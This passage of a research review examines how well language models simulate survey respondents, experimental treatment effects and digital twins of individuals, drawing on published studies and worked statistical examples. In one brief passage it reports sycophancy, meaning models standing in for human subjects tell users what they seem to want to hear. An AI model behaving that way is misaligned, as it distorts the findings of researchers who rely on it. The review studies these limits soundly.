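After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. Companies then train it to be a helpful assistant, partly by having people rate its answers and rewarding it for the kinds they prefer. This second stage makes the model much easier to use, but can also make it worse at simulating a population.

The reason is visible in the mathematics of one common training method. Let *p* be the probability that the model originally gave to an answer, and *r* a score that predicts how highly raters would rate it. The method aims for a new probability proportional to

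*p* × exp(*r*/β)

where β sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Suppose the original model answers a question as the public does, with 60% for A and 40% for B, and raters somewhat prefer A, so that its score is higher by 3β. The odds of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × exp(3) ≈ 30, which means that the model now answers A about 97% of the time. Nobody set out to remove the minority view. The training was meant to find a good answer, and a survey needs all the answers people give.

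Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that one of OpenAI's models trained with human ratings gave more than 99% of its probability to approving of Joe Biden's performance as president, at a time when the American public was split. The original models' views were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics, but training on ratings moved them towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. *Synthetic respondents*, another literature summary, lists a 2025 follow-up to Argyle and colleagues' work that similarly concluded that this kind of training suppresses minority opinions.

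An assistant may be able to state how opinion divides even when its own answers don't reflect the split. The model described earlier chose A in 200 separate calls but could also state the 70–30 split when asked. Asking for the split directly therefore avoids part of the problem. Researchers at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer products, then tried to reproduce the results with a language model. Simulating individuals from demographic personas produced three times as much error in the distribution of answers as asking the model for an overall estimate, according to Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study*.

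However, an overall estimate contains no individual respondents, so a researcher cannot use it to study how one answer relates to another.

Researchers can also retrain a model for the task. Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions*, fine-tuned language models on how different groups of Americans had answered more than 3,000 survey questions. They trained the models to predict each group's whole distribution of answers, so the models didn't have to settle on one. This reduced the gap between predicted and human answers by up to 46%, which still leaves more than half of it. The improvement carried over to a different survey and to groups not in the training data.

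### Sensitivity to set-up

Building a silicon sample involves many small decisions, such as which model to use and which facts to include about each person. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data*, Cummins (2025) combined a few of these decisions into 252 configurations and compared each with the same human data. He checked whether each configuration ranked participants correctly, matched the distribution of their answers, and reproduced the correlations between psychological scales.

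The configurations varied greatly on all three measures, and those that did well on one often did badly on another. A researcher therefore cannot rely on one configuration for every purpose. Choosing the configuration in advance would stop a researcher from picking the one that supports a favoured conclusion, but it would not make the chosen configuration accurate.

Some decisions about how to prompt a model look too trivial to report but can change its estimates. Kennedy and colleagues changed only the order of the facts they gave a model about each person, keeping the facts and wording the same. In some cases, estimates of public opinion moved by 10 percentage points or more. By comparison, the margin of error for a random sample of 1,000 people is about 3 points, and it does not measure error caused by the order of facts in a prompt.

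In 2026, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether researchers can trust a simulation when repeated runs give similar results, using a survey about plant-based alternatives to meat. Their research centre's blog summarises the study in *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026). The researchers ran the survey in three weekly waves, each with a new sample of people and several simulated samples from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. They collected 21 simulated datasets and compared 123 variables.

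The stability of the results depended on how the researchers generated the respondents. When a single prompt produced a whole batch, the waves passed 59% of the consistency checks on average. Generating respondents one after another raised this to 75%. The best method, which created a diverse set of personas and then expanded it into a larger sample, passed 86%, almost the same as the 87% for human samples. But agreement with the human answers remained below 50% under nearly all conditions. The better methods made the results more consistent but did much less to make them accurate, so getting the same answer from a repeated simulated survey is weak evidence of what a company's customers think.

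Other checks can at least rule out bad simulations. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three tests to run before spending money on a large human survey, and none of the models tested passed all three. One test checks whether the simulated differences between groups match what experts on the subject would expect. But a model that reproduces a common stereotype may pass this test because the experts share the stereotype.

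### Consumer research

The best-known favourable result comes from market research. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), researchers from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive simulated 57 surveys, with 9,300 human responses in total, in which people had rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. When asked for a rating from 1 to 5, the models chose the middle of the scale too often. The free-text method described in the first section gave much better results.

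To find the noise ceiling, the researchers split the human respondents into two groups and measured how well the average ratings from one predicted those from the other. The simulated ratings reached 90% of that ceiling. Their spread across the scale was also similar to that of the human ratings, so the method largely avoided compressed variance. Leakage is unlikely to explain these results, because the surveys were a company's internal research. Without demographic details in the personas, the simulated ratings still had a realistic spread but were much worse at distinguishing popular products from unpopular ones.

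This is good evidence that a company could use simulated consumers to choose which ideas for a new toothpaste to develop. But the surveys measured stated intentions, and people who say they will buy a product often do not. They also covered a single, familiar category of goods.

Verasight's results for coffee were much less encouraging. In *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, Morris and Leff compared simulated consumers with a nationally representative survey on which brands people knew, what they drank and what they might buy. The errors averaged 19.8 points. The model greatly overestimated how many people drink a lot of coffee and exaggerated the popularity of famous brands. Adding information about each person's related habits reduced some errors but left others large.

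The two studies do not contradict each other. Colgate-Palmolive needed to know which products people liked more, and a high correlation is enough for that. Morris and Leff measured how many people do something, so the estimate itself has to be accurate. Both studies also come from organisations with a commercial interest. PyMC Labs offers its method to clients, while Verasight sells the human surveys that such methods would replace.

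### The 2026 Senate elections

Leakage could have affected most of the tests described so far, but it cannot affect a forecast made before an election. Verasight made such forecasts for 14 competitive US Senate races in 2026 and published the outcome in *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (Verasight, 2026).

For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed statistical profile of the population, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, then estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before election day and compared them with averages of real polls from the same date.

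| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly, of 14 | 9 | 10 |

The square of the root-mean-square error is the sum of two squared parts, the lean common to all the races and the error that varies from race to race. The second part is √(8.3² − 5.7²) ≈ 6.0 points for the simulated voters and √(6.4² − 3.8²) ≈ 5.1 points for the polls. The simulated voters' stronger Republican lean therefore explains about two thirds of the difference in squared error. One possible cause of that lean is that the sample was built to match the 2024 result, which would miss voters who have since changed sides unless the model accounts for the change.

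Fourteen races are too few to settle how much better the polls were, particularly because polling errors tend to go in the same direction across states. The number of winners called correctly differs by only one. Verasight used preliminary returns from two days after the election, and it profits when clients prefer human respondents. But it fixed the forecasts in advance and published its method, so a company that sells simulated respondents could run the same test at the next election.

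Verasight regards elections as close to a best case for simulation, because party loyalty makes most votes easy to predict. Its simulated voters generally got the direction of differences between demographic groups right, correlating at 0.79 with a large survey of voters, but understated the size of those differences. They were least accurate for young people, people who had not voted in 2024, and independents. GPT-3 had also failed to predict independents' votes in Argyle and colleagues' study four years earlier.

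## Predicting the results of experiments on people

Surveys measure what people think, while experiments measure how much something changes what they think or do. To simulate an experiment, a researcher can give a language model the same persona prompts in every condition and subtract the average answers. Suppose three personas rate their intention to get vaccinated, from 0 to 100, as 40, 55 and 70 without a message and as 46, 56 and 72 with one. The averages are 55 and 58, so the simulated treatment effect is 3 points. For *N* personas, where *Ŷᵢ*(1) and *Ŷᵢ*(0) are persona *i*'s answers with and without the message, the effect is

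(1/*N*) Σ [*Ŷᵢ*(1) − *Ŷᵢ*(0)]

Human experiments usually put different people in each condition, because someone who has read a message can't respond as if they hadn't. The groups therefore differ slightly by chance, while simulated groups are identical until the message appears in the prompt. Subtracting one condition's result from the other's also removes any error that is the same in both.

### Seventy survey experiments

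In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, could predict the results of 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The original researchers had used nationally representative samples of Americans and preregistered their experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting data. Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples would answer in each condition, then compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict 469 effects.

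*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 draft by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the models' predictions and the real effects, based on 476 effects and 105,165 participants. The predictions therefore account for about 72% of the variation in the real effects (0.85 squared).

GPT-4 was about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts of the results. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because averaging partly cancels individual forecasters' mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that GPT-4's predictions combined with the human ones were more accurate than either alone, so the two must have made partly different mistakes.

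Leakage of the studies' results into GPT-4's training data does not explain its accuracy. Its predictions were still highly correlated with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted online before its training data ended, and the 2024 draft reported a correlation of 0.90 for unpublished studies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also predicted the effects well.

The predictions were less accurate for 15 megastudies, very large experiments that each compare many interventions. Correlations across their 606 effects were lower than in the main archive but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. This may be because a megastudy's interventions often share a goal, such as persuading people to get vaccinated, so their effects may be close together and hard to rank. A collection of 70 unrelated experiments probably contains more obvious differences between strong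 and weak treatments.

GPT-4 also consistently overestimated the size of the effects. According to Bickley, its predictions were about twice as large as the real effects. Other studies have found that this factor varies, so researchers can't correct every prediction by halving it.

### Published experiments in psychology and management

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, simulated 156 experiments, published in leading journals, in which participants read about an invented situation and said how they would respond. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Li thought such experiments would suit a language model because even human participants need no personal experience of the situation. The team ran nearly 700 tests of main effects and more than 160 tests of interactions on GPT-4, Claude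 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3.

The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. In an interaction, a treatment's effect differs between circumstances or groups, as when praise motivates new employees more than experienced ones. The gap was wider in an earlier test on media research, *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024), where simulated participants reproduced 76% of main effects (84 of 111) but only 27% of interactions. Interactions are also harder to reproduce with people, partly because detecting them takes larger samples.

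The models did much worse when the original experiment had found no effect. They produced a statistically significant result in 68% to 83% of these cases, about as often as they reproduced effects found in people. Suppose a researcher simulates 100 experiments, half of which would show an effect in people, and the model gives a significant result for 80% of those and 75% of the rest. About 78 simulations will be significant, and 40 of them, or 51%, will match an effect in people. If she chose experiments at random, 50% would show an effect.

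Some of these false positives may be real effects that the original experiments were too small to detect. Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated data may contain less noise, but they also warn that the models may exaggerate effects. Their simulated effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones on a standard scale. Hullman and colleagues put the correlation between these simulated and human effect sizes at roughly 0.5, well below the 0.85 in the 2024 draft on survey experiments.

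The models reproduced far fewer results on race, gender and ethics. Li blames the safeguards that companies build into them. The models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This is a serious problem for research on prejudice, because researchers cannot learn what increases or reduces prejudice from simulated participants that never give a prejudiced answer.

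### How false positives can accompany a high correlation

Suppose an experiment tests five messages, with 500 people reading each one and another 500 in a control group. Participants then rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100. A researcher simulates the same experiment with the same number of respondents, and gets these invented results:

| Message | Effect in people (points) | Simulated effect (points) |
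|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 10 |

The correlation is 1, because each simulated effect is twice the human effect plus 2 points. Significance also depends on how much answers vary within each group. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect must exceed about 1.96 × 25 × √(2/500) ≈ 3.1 points to be significant, and only message E has a large enough effect. If the simulated ratings have a standard deviation of 10, the threshold falls to about 1.2 points, and all five simulated effects exceed it. The model ranks the messages perfectly but produces significant effects for the four messages that had no significant effect in people.

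The exaggerated effects and the reduced spread both contribute to the false positives. Li gives the same explanation for his team's results. He says human participants are distracted by other thoughts, while repeated calls to a model are essentially the same participant, so differences between groups are larger with a model and differences within groups are smaller.

Some earlier models gave almost the same answer each time they were asked a question. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* reports that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, did this on some questions about politics and morality. In one survey it identified as conservative 99.6% of the time, but as liberal 99.3% of the time when the options were in reverse order. When answers vary so little, even a tiny difference between two conditions becomes statistically significant. Some larger models had a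 related fault known as hyper-accuracy. When told to answer general-knowledge questions as ordinary people would, they gave the exact answer almost every time, although real people's guesses vary widely.

Sycophancy may also lead a model to exaggerate the effect that experimenters expect. Stanford University (2025) reports that language models standing in for human subjects often tell the user what the user seems to want to hear. An experiment's materials often make its hypothesis easy to guess.

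### Realistic answers with the wrong effects

A researcher planning a new intervention usually has no experimental results to check a simulation against, but may have survey answers from the same population. A model that reproduces those answers may still mispredict the effect of the intervention. The effect is a difference between two averages, and small errors in the averages can badly distort it, as in the earlier example of donations to charity.

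Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether models that simulate people's answers realistically also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries, which had tried 11 ways of changing people's beliefs about climate change, their support for climate policies and their environmental behaviour. Li and Ji simulated each participant with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions based on human data, with average errors on a 100-point scale of about 25 points for the models and 23 for the regressions. But the models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions.

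Choosing a prompt for the realism of its simulated answers could make the estimated treatment effects even less accurate. Li and Ji compared prompts using only the control group, as a researcher without experimental results would have to do. Adding the answers of similar respondents to the prompt made the simulated answers most realistic, but it increased the error in the treatment effects for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's predictions of environmental behaviour, the error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Telling the model to reason from a person's values to their actions reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but the control group comparisons did not consistently favour that prompt.

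The models were least accurate about behaviour. Among people, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with environmental action (0.11). In GPT-4o-mini's answers, the correlation was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. This suggests that the model partly inferred what people would do from what they believed. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, the predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those on behaviour followed no consistent pattern.

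Li and Ji used small models that are no longer current, so newer ones may make smaller errors. However, in two further experiments with 20,785 participants, models that gave more realistic answers also did not consistently predict treatment effects more accurately. Researchers therefore need to test a new model's predictions of treatment effects directly, even if its survey answers look realistic.

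### Fine-tuning on past experiments

Fine-tuning, the method behind Centaur, can make simulated answers more realistic in experiments that were not in the training data. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. The researchers fine-tuned models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40.

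The error in a simulation can be measured as how far its answers would have to move along the response scale, on average, to match the distribution of human answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, fine-tuning reduced this distance from 20.5% of the scale to 15.1%. GPT-4o's distance was 17.4% without fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Qwen did no better than spreading the answers evenly across the scale, which would have given a distance of 20.3%. Random resamples of the human answers differed from the full set by 12.5%, which is a rough limit on how well any model could do.

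The same fine-tuning slightly reduced Qwen's accuracy at predicting individual answers, from 72.9% to 69.5%, where 100% is a perfect match. This can happen when people's answers vary for reasons their demographic details do not explain. Suppose a quarter of participants answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. A model that always predicts 4 will be off by 0.5 on average. A model that gives the three answers in the right proportions, but assigns them to participants at random, will be off by 0.75. The second model is more useful for simulating an experiment because it reproduces the spread of answers.

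Fine-tuning helped most when the model was trained on other conditions of the same experiment. Kolluri and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on three quarters of the conditions and tested it on the rest, and the distance between its answers and the human answers fell by 71%. A laboratory that has tested 20 messages on one outcome could use this method to screen new ones.

These scores measure answers within each condition and do not directly test treatment effects. The remaining distance, 15% of the scale, is larger than many effects social scientists study. Subtracting one condition's average from another's will remove that error only if it is similar in both conditions. All the data come from the United States, so the tests do not show whether the improvement would carry over to other countries.

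### Newer models and direct forecasts

Some newer simulations have produced effects of about the right size, but the results still depend heavily on the model. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some also saw a label with an AI system's judgement of each headline. They simulated every rating with three models and analysed the human and simulated data in the same way.

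All three models predicted that the labels would raise ratings, as they did with people. In the human data, the labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in ratings that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The figure was 0.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.1% for Google's Gemma 2 9B, but 16.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, more than 50 times the human figure. Gemma also greatly exaggerated how much the labels' effect depended on a participant's politics. The three models would have scored equally well on a test that checked only the direction of the main effect.

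*LLMs in the Lab* reports a similar pattern in experiments on mathematical reasoning and social judgement. Given only the experiments' preregistrations, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity all simulated data with effects in the right direction. Gemini consistently overestimated the size of the effects, while Perplexity's estimates were the most accurate.

Researchers can also skip the simulated participants and ask a model to forecast the treatment effect. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tried this on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5.

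In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) later tested direct forecasts on many more studies. She gave six models the plans for economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results that came out after each model's training data ended. The full sample contained 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from the 21 papers released since May 2026. Half of its forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect, which is less than one point on a test with a standard deviation of 15. When the average effect from the other papers was used as the forecast, half were within 0.082 standard deviations.

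These forecasts overstated effects much less than earlier simulations did. For the three newest models, each increase of 0.10 standard deviations in the forecast corresponded to an increase of about 0.09 in the reported effect. The models also gave a range for each effect that was meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a researcher could use the ranges to find the questions on which a new experiment would be most informative.

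The improvement may come from the newer models, from asking for the effect directly or from the choice of experiments, since Vivalt did not simulate participants for comparison. A model asked for a treatment effect can draw on the fact that most interventions have small effects, whereas a model answering as one persona has no obvious way to use that fact. Her sample may also favour the models. She could match only some of her 14,103 possible questions to a suitable published result. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and models tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

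### Choosing what to test on people

Predictions can help researchers choose among interventions even when they overstate the effects. Suppose the effects of 20 messages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best message will typically be about 3.7 points better than average. A researcher who picks the message with the highest predicted effect can expect to beat a random choice by about 3.7 points times the correlation between predicted and real effects, which is 3.2 points at a correlation of 0.85 and 1.9 points at 0.5.

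The benefit depends on the correlation among the messages she is comparing, which the megastudies suggest may be lower than the correlation across a varied collection of experiments. Testing several of the top-ranked messages on people is therefore safer than relying on the first. The same method can also do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Bickley warns that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone choose the most effective ones.

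Choosing designs by statistical significance works much worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, 100 of which had a real effect, the model left 440 to test on people. If it had instead given a significant result for 75% of the designs with no effect, in line with Cui and colleagues' results, it would have left 755.

Inflated predictions can also lead researchers to recruit too few people. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations with 80% probability takes about 1,570 people per group. If a simulation doubles the effect to 0.2, the same calculation gives about 390. An experiment of that size would detect the real effect only about 29% of the time, and the researcher might abandon an intervention that works. Researchers who use a simulation to plan a sample should therefore first check how closely the same model and prompt predict the effect sizes found in similar human experiments.

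Accurate predictions for one population are weak evidence that a model will be accurate for another. Ashokkumar and colleagues studied only Americans, and even there GPT-4 predicted some effects more accurately for white and Republican samples. In *Simulating Public Opinion*, GPT-4 was tested on 319 published field experiments, which study people in everyday settings. It chose the right outcome about 78% of the time but did worse on studies that were about gender or set outside the West. Researchers also can't tell from surveys alone in which countries a model will predict experiments well. In Li and Ji's study, only three of the ten countries where GPT-4o-mini gave the most realistic survey answers were also among the ten where it predicted treatment effects best.

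## Simulating particular individuals

A persona prompt that gives only someone's age, sex, race and politics fits thousands of people, so it can't capture how they differ. A digital twin should do better, because its prompt holds a long record of what one real person has said. Two large projects, one led from Stanford and the other from Columbia, compared twins' answers with those of the people they represent and reached different conclusions about how well the method works.

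### Interviews and questionnaires

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, created simulated twins of 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The interviewer first asked participants for their life story, then asked about subjects such as work, money, health, religion and politics. After each reply, a language model decided whether to ask a follow-up question. For example, it might ask about favourite trails after a participant mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, but move on after a participant said they were a dentist.

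Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average, then filled in the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments.

To make a prediction, the researchers put the whole transcript into a prompt with up to four survey questions and told the model to answer as that participant. Other twins received the participant's survey answers instead of the interview, or both together. The researchers always removed the answers the model had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions from the test because the interview had asked much the same thing, which left 150 questions.

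*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used only questionnaires. Its 2,058 American participants answered 500 questions over three sessions, including personality scales, reasoning problems, financial literacy tests and well-known experiments on biased judgement. One person's questions and answers fill about 128,000 characters, all of which can fit in the prompt for a "twin", a model simulating that person. Anyone can download the data to build and test twins, whereas Park and colleagues have not released their interviews, which are hard to make anonymous.

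### The same people two weeks later

To account for people's inconsistency, both teams asked the same people questions again about two weeks later. Park and colleagues' participants repeated 79.5% of their survey answers. Toubia and colleagues' participants scored 81.7% on a measure that gives partial credit for answers close to the original ones.

People who retake a survey after two weeks tend to repeat their answers, because few attitudes change in that time and some people remember what they said. On 108 of 131 survey questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent than would be expected from an earlier study of the General Social Survey, which questioned people every two years. Their own consistency is therefore a demanding standard for a twin.

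A person's own consistency is not a strict upper limit on the accuracy of their digital twin. Suppose a woman would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten. Two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a twin that always answers yes will match 90% of her answers.

### What the 85% meant

Park and colleagues posted the first version of their study in 2024 and a heavily revised one in November 2026. The main result of the 2024 version was that twins using GPT-4o and the interviews reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves.

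In the 2026 version, the GPT-4o interview twins match 65.6% of people's answers, or 83% of the 79.5% that people themselves match when retested. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question already matches 59.3%, or 75% of people's own consistency. The twins close less than a third of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

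The main results in the 2026 version come from Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model from Anthropic:

| Method of prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with a short self-description | 59.7% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
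| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| Participants' own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. Using the interview and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers.

The fine-tuned model is Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. Unlike the ordinary twins, it therefore needs human data on every question it predicts. A model trained the same way but given only demographics reached just 62.2%, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual.

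Interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. Park and colleagues estimated that an interview contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Much of the interview was unnecessary, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave an accuracy of 68.7%, which suggests that the content of the interview mattered much more than the participant's wording.

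None of this helped with the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share, entrust to a partner or pay into a common pot. Twins with demographics missed participants' choices by an average of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and twins with interviews and survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The fine-tuned model reduced the error to 0.24, but only by predicting almost the same choices for everyone.

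### Eight distortions in the sample

Accurate twins can still add up to a misleading sample. Park and colleagues measured eight distortions that earlier studies had found in simulated data, most of them familiar from the surveys and experiments already described. They then calculated how much of each distortion disappeared when they replaced demographics with richer information:

| Distortion | Removed by interview and survey answers | Removed by fine-tuning as well |
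|---|---|---|
| Average answers differ from people's | 50% | 64% |
| Answers vary too little (compressed variance) | 57% | 67% |
| The wrong shares of people choose each option | 49% | 62% |
| Answers to different questions are too closely related | 60% | 71% |
| One dimension explains too much of the variation | 64% | 77% |
| Attitudes follow political ideology too closely | 60% | 76% |
| Treatment effects are too large | 46% | 100% |
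| Choices in games are too close to the most profitable ones | −4% | −7% |

The median reduction was 53.5% for the twins and 69.3% for the fine-tuned model. A large relative improvement can still leave a serious error. Twins with both kinds of information exaggerated the typical treatment effect by a factor of 4.9, compared with 8.2 for twins with only demographics. The 100% figure for fine-tuning is weak evidence of how the model would perform in new experiments, because it had trained on other participants' answers in the same five experiments.

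An ordinary public survey matched the distribution of opinion in the whole sample better than the twins did. Park and colleagues compared their participants' answers with those from the 2022 General Social Survey. On average, 7.1% of the survey's answers would have to change to match the participants' distribution, compared with 10.6% for the best twins. Researchers who want to know how opinion divides on a question should therefore use a good survey if one has already asked it. The twins add information about which person gave which answer.

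### Nineteen new studies

In *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* (Peng, Brucks and colleagues, 2026), the Columbia team tested twins on questions further from the original data. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics as different as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the sharing of misinformation. Some used unpublished materials, which reduced the risk of leakage.

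To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the distance between the person's answer and the twin's answer by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 83%. Twins using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored 74.8% on average. Random answers scored 62.9%. GPT-4.1 scored 73.4% with no information about the person and 74.6% with demographics only, so the 500 earlier answers improved accuracy by 1.4 points at most.

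The twins were more useful for telling people apart. The average correlation between twins and people was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for twins with demographics and 0.08 for the model with no personal information. Even so, that accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. The twins also estimated the average answer poorly, differing from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, roughly the error expected from asking only ten people.

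Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The highest correlation was 0.23, from the original GPT-4.1 with a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. Centaur, the model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on psychology experiments, did worse than GPT-4.1.

### Accuracy and correlation

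Digital twins can score 75% for accuracy with a correlation of only 0.20 because many answers fall near the middle of a scale. A model that gives everyone a middling answer will seldom be far off, but its correlation with people's answers will be close to zero because its answers don't reflect how people differ.

The difference between accuracy and correlation is especially clear in one of the 164 outcomes, a rating of how much participants felt a lack of control. Twins given only demographics were 89.2% accurate, but their correlation with the participants was only 0.105. Giving them the full record raised the correlation to 0.555 but the accuracy to just 90.7%.

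Peng and colleagues explain this with two imaginary people of similar backgrounds, who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins with demographics might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. Each answer is one point off, so accuracy is 83% in both cases, but only the twins with the full record rank the two people correctly.

Park and colleagues report much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues, partly because the two teams calculate them differently. For personality, Park and colleagues correlate each participant's scores on five traits, such as extraversion and openness, with the twin's five scores, and average the results over all participants. Peng and colleagues correlate participants' answers with their twins' answers across participants, for each question separately.

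Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara rate how much they enjoy holidays, work and housework from 0 to 10. Ann answers 9, 6 and 3, Ben answers 8, 5 and 2, and Cara answers 7, 4 and 1. A model gives all three the same twin, which answers 8, 5 and 2. Across questions, the twin's answers correlate perfectly with each person's, because all three prefer holidays to work and work to housework. Across people, Peng and colleagues would count the correlation as zero, because the twin's answers don't vary. The correlation across questions shows whether a twin captures which things a person rates higher than others. Social scientists usually want to know who rates a thing higher than other people do, which is what the correlation across people measures.

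A model can do well across questions just by predicting typical answers. In Park and colleagues' personality test, simulated twins based on demographics reached a correlation of 0.73, but their average error was as large as that from predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. Twins based on interviews and survey answers reached 0.86, and participants who retook the test reached 0.95.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated correlations across people and across questions for twins based on the Twin-2K-500 data. With six language models, most correlations across people were below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large.

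The choice of method does not explain the whole difference between the two teams. For survey questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues also report a correlation across people, which was 0.64 for twins with interviews and survey answers and 0.76 for people's own retest. Their type of correlation estimates the relationship between the attitudes behind the answers and tends to give higher figures, but that is probably not enough to account for the gap between 0.64 and 0.20.

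### Stereotyped and over-rational answers

Peng and colleagues identified five ways the twins distorted people's answers. The twins stayed too close to the model's default answers, relied too much on demographics, represented some groups better than others, leaned towards certain opinions, and appeared more rational and better informed than people are.

The twins' answers were closer to those of the same model with no personal information than to those of the people they simulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed on average by 0.25 from the person's answers, 0.18 from the uninformed model's, and 0.13 from those of twins with demographics. Some of the difference from the person is unavoidable, because people's answers contain random variation that no twin could match. But on a similar test, Park and colleagues' best twins were closer to the person, agreeing with the person on 73% of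 survey questions and with the uninformed model on 64%. Twins with demographics agreed with the person on 61% and with the uninformed model on 75%.

Compared with their human counterparts, Peng and colleagues' twins expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms, and they rated targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy. These differences were not simply left-wing or right-wing. On survey questions related to ideology, Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean towards either side.

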